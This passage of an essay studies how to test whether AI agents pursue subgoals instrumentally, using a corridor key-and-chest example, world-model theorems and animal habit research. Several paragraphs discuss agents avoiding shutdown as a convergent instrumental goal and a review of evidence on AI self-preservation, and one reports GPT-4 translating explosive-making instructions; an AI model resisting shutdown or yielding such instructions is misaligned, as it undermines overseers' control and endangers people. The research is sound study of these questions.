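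The theorem requires the agent to do well, without retraining, under changes to every variable that affects its success. The agent is told what has changed. Unannounced changes would be harder, so an agent that copes with those needs at least as much knowledge. The best decision must depend on the environment, and the theorem excludes some finely tuned environments in which a variable happens to make no difference to the average result. If the agent is slightly suboptimal, the recovered model is slightly inaccurate. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its success, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain. This assumption excludes the corridor and most other cases of instrumental behaviour, though Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended to them.

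Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do allow actions to affect the environment, but they vary the goal instead. A goal may consist of up to n subgoals in sequence, such as getting a key and then opening a chest, or a choice between such sequences. The agent must succeed at every goal with at least 1 − δ times the best achievable probability. If n is greater than 1, its policy then determines an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

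√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 when n is 101 and about 0.02 when n is 1,001. The proof again relies on giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. The agent's first move shows which goal it is more likely to achieve, and a series of such choices narrows down the probability.

An agent that only has to reach the next state needs no such model. Richens and colleagues construct a policy that is optimal for all such goals, whatever the transition probabilities. This fits the idea that instrumental behaviour requires some knowledge of consequences, since an action such as fetching a key helps only several steps later.

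The method was also tested on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The recovered probabilities still had a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state, follows a deterministic policy, and can get from any state to any other. The last assumption rules out permanent shutdown and the corridor, because opening the chest there ends the run. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly hidden and stochastic settings, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves related theorems about decisions under uncertainty.

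The more important limitation for instrumental behaviour is that the theorem proves only that the policy contains the information. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove the agent uses that information to plan. An agent might know exactly what a key does and still collect more keys than it needs. The researchers also note that coping with changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. For example, an agent can plan for any goal if it can predict two variables that change together, but if someone intervenes on one of them, it has to know which causes which.

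Work from 2026 drops the assumption of near-optimal performance and looks at the structure of the policy instead. It models a policy as an automaton, a machine with a finite number of internal states. The automaton reads the goal and the history and outputs an action. The environment gains new states and goals at each stage, without limit, and a policy counts as more robust the faster its total success grows with the environment.

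A policy consisting of a finite table of memorised responses and a default action for everything else eventually meets mostly situations outside its table. From then on, its success grows no faster than that of a policy that always takes the default action. A policy more robust than every single-action policy therefore can't be such a table. It must take each of at least two actions on infinitely many inputs, which a machine with finitely many internal states can do only by looping.

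This rules out an agent that has only memorised a list of routes, like the one in the corridor. But it does not show that the agent plans, because a machine that went left after an even number of steps and right after an odd number would also contain the required loops.

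## Where the two kinds of robustness overlap and where they come apart

The tests differ in what the experimenter changes and whether anyone then finds a new policy. In the table, "the right action" means the best action given the environment's true state, regardless of what is in the agent's memory.

| Test | What changes | What stays fixed | New policy? | Does the right action change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
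| Corrupt the observations | What the policy receives | Environment, policy | No | No |
| Edit memory or activations | The internal state | Environment, policy | No | No |
| Reword the prompt but keep the task | The wording | Task, policy | No | No |
| Move the agent mid-task | The agent's position | Rules, rewards, senses, policy | No | The next step often does, the subgoal usually doesn't |
| Draw a new goal | The reward function | States, actions, transitions | Yes | Often |
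| Choose a new environment | Transitions, and perhaps rewards | The method of solving or training | Yes | Often |
| Put a trained agent in a changed environment | Layout or transitions | Policy | No | Sometimes |
| Make the subgoal useless | The fact that made it useful | Final goal, policy | No | Yes |

### One disturbance, two descriptions

Suppose a faulty sensor reports every cell number one too high. An engineer could describe this as a disturbance to the agent or as an environment where cell 2 looks like "3". Zhang and colleagues proved that any fixed rule that corrupts observations can be described the second way. In the state-adversarial MDP, ν(o | s) is the probability that the rule shows the agent o when the true state is s. A partially observable MDP has an observation function O(o | s), which gives the probability of each observation in each state. If we set O equal to ν and keep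 everything else the same, the best policy in the new environment is also the best policy against the rule.

This is how they found the policy with memory that almost entirely defeats the adversary in the grid world with traps. They kept the adversary fixed, made its false reports part of the environment and ran a standard solver, which returned a policy with eight internal states. The same false reports therefore showed that the original policy was not robust to perturbation and defined a new environment for the new policy.

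The rewriting fails if the adversary can respond to the policy. A worst-case adversary picks the false observations that hurt the current policy most, so they change when the policy changes, and no single observation function describes them for every policy. Zhang and colleagues (2020) show that there may then be no policy that is best in every state among those that act on the current observation alone, because doing better in one state can mean doing worse in another. An ordinary finite MDP with discounting always has such a policy.

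An agent's internal state can also be treated as part of the environment's state. Gunter and colleagues treat the contents of memory this way so that their theorems about fixed policies also cover agents that learn. In the corridor, a state would then consist of the agent's cell, whether it has the key, and whether it has a record of the key. Erasing the record would move the agent to another state, much as pushing it into another cell would. The overlap also appeared in the maze experiments, where the researchers could redirect the agent by moving the cheese or by editing the channels that tracked it.

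This also makes it harder to say whether the same policy persists. If a system keeps learning, its policy is usually described as changing, but the policy is fixed if everything the system has learned counts as part of the state.

### What the agent's interface settles

Alex Turner argued that such descriptions are less arbitrary than they look. Critics had objected that his power-seeking results depended on subjective modelling choices. In the Pac-Man example, dying to the ghost counts as one final state, but someone could count it as a vast number of states that look alike, and most reward functions would then favour dying.

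Turner replied that whoever builds the agent settles this by choosing how to encode its observations and actions. These encodings are the agent's interface with the world, and together with how the world behaves, they determine the MDP. The suggestion about the ghost is therefore a factual claim about the encoding, and it is false for Pac-Man.

The policy's interface determines whether a disturbance belongs to the environment or to the policy. Noise in a camera cable reaches the policy as input, so it belongs to the environment. A change to the activations of a middle layer happens inside the policy. A disturbance to recurrent memory could belong to either, depending on whether the builder treats the memory as one of the policy's inputs.

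One critic objected that choosing the architecture is subjective, since people can usually encode a problem in several ways. Turner agreed that there is no single correct encoding. He claimed only that no subjective choice remains once the agent's encodings are given.

How the environment is encoded can determine whether there is any instrumental convergence to find. If a chatbot's environment consists only of the text so far, and nothing can stop the chatbot from adding more, then every string leads to a different state with equally many continuations, as Turner pointed out. Reward functions as a whole therefore favour no string over another. If the environment also includes the computer that runs the chatbot, and someone can switch that computer off, staying on may be useful for most goals.

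### What survives the rewriting

However we describe a disturbance, it matters whether the agent can take it into account when choosing its policy. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) call a change "pre-policy" if the agent can do this and "post-policy" if the change comes too late. In their example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Trying to go right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

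Now suppose the cheese is on the left with probability 0.9 instead. A mouse that still goes right gets it 30% of the time, while a mouse that has learned about the change goes left and gets it 70% of the time. The same change to the world tests perturbation robustness if the mouse keeps its old policy (and we count the cheese's position as something the mouse misjudges), and environment-choice robustness if the mouse chooses a new one.

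Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A thermostat isn't an agent by this definition, because it wouldn't adapt if someone made the heater cool the room, and a frozen policy generally isn't one for the same reason. The training process does count as an agent, because it would have produced a different policy if actions had had different effects. This matters for tests of instrumental behaviour because training may have favoured fetching keys because they led to chests, while the resulting network would fetch them even if they didn't.

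A frozen policy can still respond to changes it observes. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) notes that such a policy is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, and non-adaptive if we focus on how it always responds the same way to the same input.

This matters in practice for language models, because the goal is part of their input. In *EVOKE*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) hold the state and the history fixed and change only the goal. At a checkout page, for example, an agent should place the order if the goal is to buy now, but return to the cart if the goal is to revise the selection. An agent that has only learned to place orders on checkout pages will get the second case wrong. Guo and colleagues train on such cases because they think that training each situation under a single goal encourages this kind of habit. If the same cases were used as a test, they would vary the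 goal without replacing the policy, and so combine features of both kinds of robustness.

The other remaining difference is what counts as success. A successful agent still gets the key when the sign in the corridor is false, by a longer route if necessary, but leaves the key alone when the door is open. An experimenter who rewards unchanged behaviour will therefore be right in the first case and wrong in the second.

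### Scoring the corridor

The difference is easy to calculate in the corridor. The rules are the same as before, with the key in cell 1 and the chest in cell 7, except that a failed attempt to walk through the door also reduces the reward by 1. Suppose the agent can tell whether it has a key only when it reaches the cell where it expects to find one.

The table compares an agent trying to reach the chest with one that always walks two steps left and six steps right. The second agent ignores the sign and any record of the key.

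| Situation | What the chest-seeking agent does | Its score | Score of the fixed route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing disturbed | Fetches the key, then opens the chest | 12 | 12 |
| False sign puts the key in cell 4 | Tries cell 4, then searches to the left | 10 | 12 |
| Record of the key erased in cell 4, on the way to the chest | Goes back to cell 1, then to the chest | 6 | 12 |
| False record of having the key at the start | Tries the door, then fetches the key | 7 | 12 |
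| Door open, and the sign shows this | Walks straight to the chest | 16 | 12 |

Erasing the record adds the most steps. The agent has already taken five steps, then takes three back to cell 1 and six to the chest, for a total of 14. With the false record, it takes two steps to the door, makes one failed attempt, then takes four steps to the key and six to the chest. The score of 7 assumes that the agent recovers after the failed attempt.

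The fixed-route agent loses no points in any of the three disturbed cases, so it is the more robust of the two by score, although neither the door nor the chest affects what it does. The chest-seeking agent loses points because it acts on information that is now wrong. Both agents still get the key and open the chest every time, so they are equally robust if we measure only that. We can't tell from either measure which agent is fetching the key for a reason, but we can from the open-door case, because only the chest-seeking agent changes its route.

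Moving the agent would expose this habit, but it would not expose an agent that always goes to the key's cell from wherever it is and then turns right. That agent would also fail only when the door is open.

### Taking away the subgoal's usefulness

Psychologists face the same problem with animals. A rat may press a lever to get food or out of habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the usual test. Once the rat has learned to press, the experimenters give it the food separately, paired with a drug that causes sickness. They then let the rat press the lever again, but without delivering any food. A rat that had been pressing to get the food now presses less, while a rat pressing out of habit continues, even though it would reject the food.

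This is like making the chest worthless. Opening the door is closer to contingency degradation, another standard test. In that test, as *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* explains, the animal receives the reward whether or not it performs the action, and it becomes less likely to perform it.

Bouton reports that habits depend more on their context than goal-directed actions do, so behaviour that survives a change of setting is somewhat better evidence of a purpose than behaviour that survives noise. Whether an action becomes a habit also depends on training. When rats could earn food during only about half of the tones that signalled it, their pressing was still goal-directed after 66 sessions. When they could earn food during every tone, pressing became a habit. Something similar may have happened in Keys and Chests, though Bouton's explanation for the rats involves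 attention and may not apply to neural networks.

A frozen policy can't learn over repeated trials that the reward now comes without the action, so it needs a cue like the sign in the corridor. Even agents that keep learning may be slow to adjust. In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022), a simulated agent took longer to reduce its responses after contingency degradation if it had trained for longer.

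Failing to stop is also hard to interpret. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, trained people to press keys for coins. During training, pressing had a 60% chance of producing a reward and not pressing had none. In the test, the chance was still 60% for pressing but rose to 90% for not pressing. In the first experiment, 50 participants pressed much less in the test, and they adjusted about equally well whether they had completed 6 or 24 blocks of training. But their judgements of whether pressing helped varied widely, so some who kept pressing may not have noticed the change.

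The psychologists Turner and Balleine point out in *Stimulus control of habits* (2023) that these tests can confirm that an action is goal-directed but can't identify a habit. The same asymmetry applies to the corridor with the open door. If the agent leaves the key alone, that is good evidence that the key was a means to an end, but there are several possible explanations if the agent fetches it anyway.

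### Guaranteeing the key or opening the door

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, turn a similar idea into a definition of intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action at least as good. For a policy π, an alternative π′ and an outcome Y, the main condition is

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

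where U is the agent's utility. (The full definition also excludes side effects, by requiring that no smaller set of fixed outcomes would be enough.) In the corridor, fetching the key gives 12. Walking straight to the chest with a guaranteed key gives 16, so the agent intends to get the key.

This doesn't show that the key is only a means, because an agent that values keys for their own sake would also skip the trip if it already had one. To distinguish these cases, the experimenter should open the door without providing the key. If the agent values having the key at v, in addition to the chest, fetching the key first gives 12 + v and walking straight to the chest gives 16. The agent makes the detour only if v is greater than 4, so the test can't detect a weaker attachment to keys. Moving the key to cell 2 would shorten the detour and lower the threshold to 2.

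Ward and colleagues also applied their definition to GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin. This suggests that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user medical help.

The intervention can also give a misleading result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition of intention implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the added statement may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

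A language model might stop doing something that is no longer useful because its training text describes many people who do the same, and stopping is how such a text would continue. This explanation doesn't apply to rats. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, audited 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them. None had ruled out extrapolation from training text. Schulz and Scheuber favour experiments in which the change follows from the outcomes of the machine's own actions, without any text that describes it. For an agent with tools, this might mean letting it discover that the door is open when it tries a command, instead of telling it in the prompt.

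Uncertainty about what a test measures also affects evidence about loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated self-preservation "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely the behaviour is. Such evidence is easier to interpret when a study includes a condition in which staying on no longer helps with the task, such as the shutdown after the task in Google DeepMind's study.

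### Passing one test and failing another

An agent that wants to count the sand on Boracay might still reach the island if its maps were noisy, its memory were partly erased, or it were moved to another city. The trip would then have high perturbation robustness but little environment-choice robustness, since few other goals require it.

Conversely, avoiding shutdown can be robust to the choice of goal but not to a single false observation. In the textbook environment where 10/11 of reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, each optimal policy could be a table that lists an action for every state. If someone misreports the state at the wrong moment, the table may give the action that leads to shutdown.

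An agent that stops pursuing a subgoal once it becomes useless isn't necessarily robust to perturbations either. It could understand what keys are for and still fail to recognise one when a few pixels change.

### The case for small perturbations

A practical researcher might reply that we can sample and bound only small perturbations. The permitted false observations form a definite set, but we have no comparable list of all environments and no agreed way to sample them. Real sensors also make small errors, so the results are clearly useful.

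This is a good reason to run perturbation tests on any agent that has to work reliably. But these tests set a limit on how much reward the agent may lose or how much its behaviour may change, and the fixed route in the corridor does well on both measures. Tightening the limit would not make the walk to the key any more instrumental.

The experimenter can test for usefulness without surveying all environments, by running copies of the same frozen agent in two corridors, one with the door locked and one with it open, as often as necessary. Repeating this with the key and chest in different cells would make it harder for the agent to pass with a memorised route. The results would apply only to the corridors sampled, just as results for small perturbations apply only to the disturbances the experimenter allowed.
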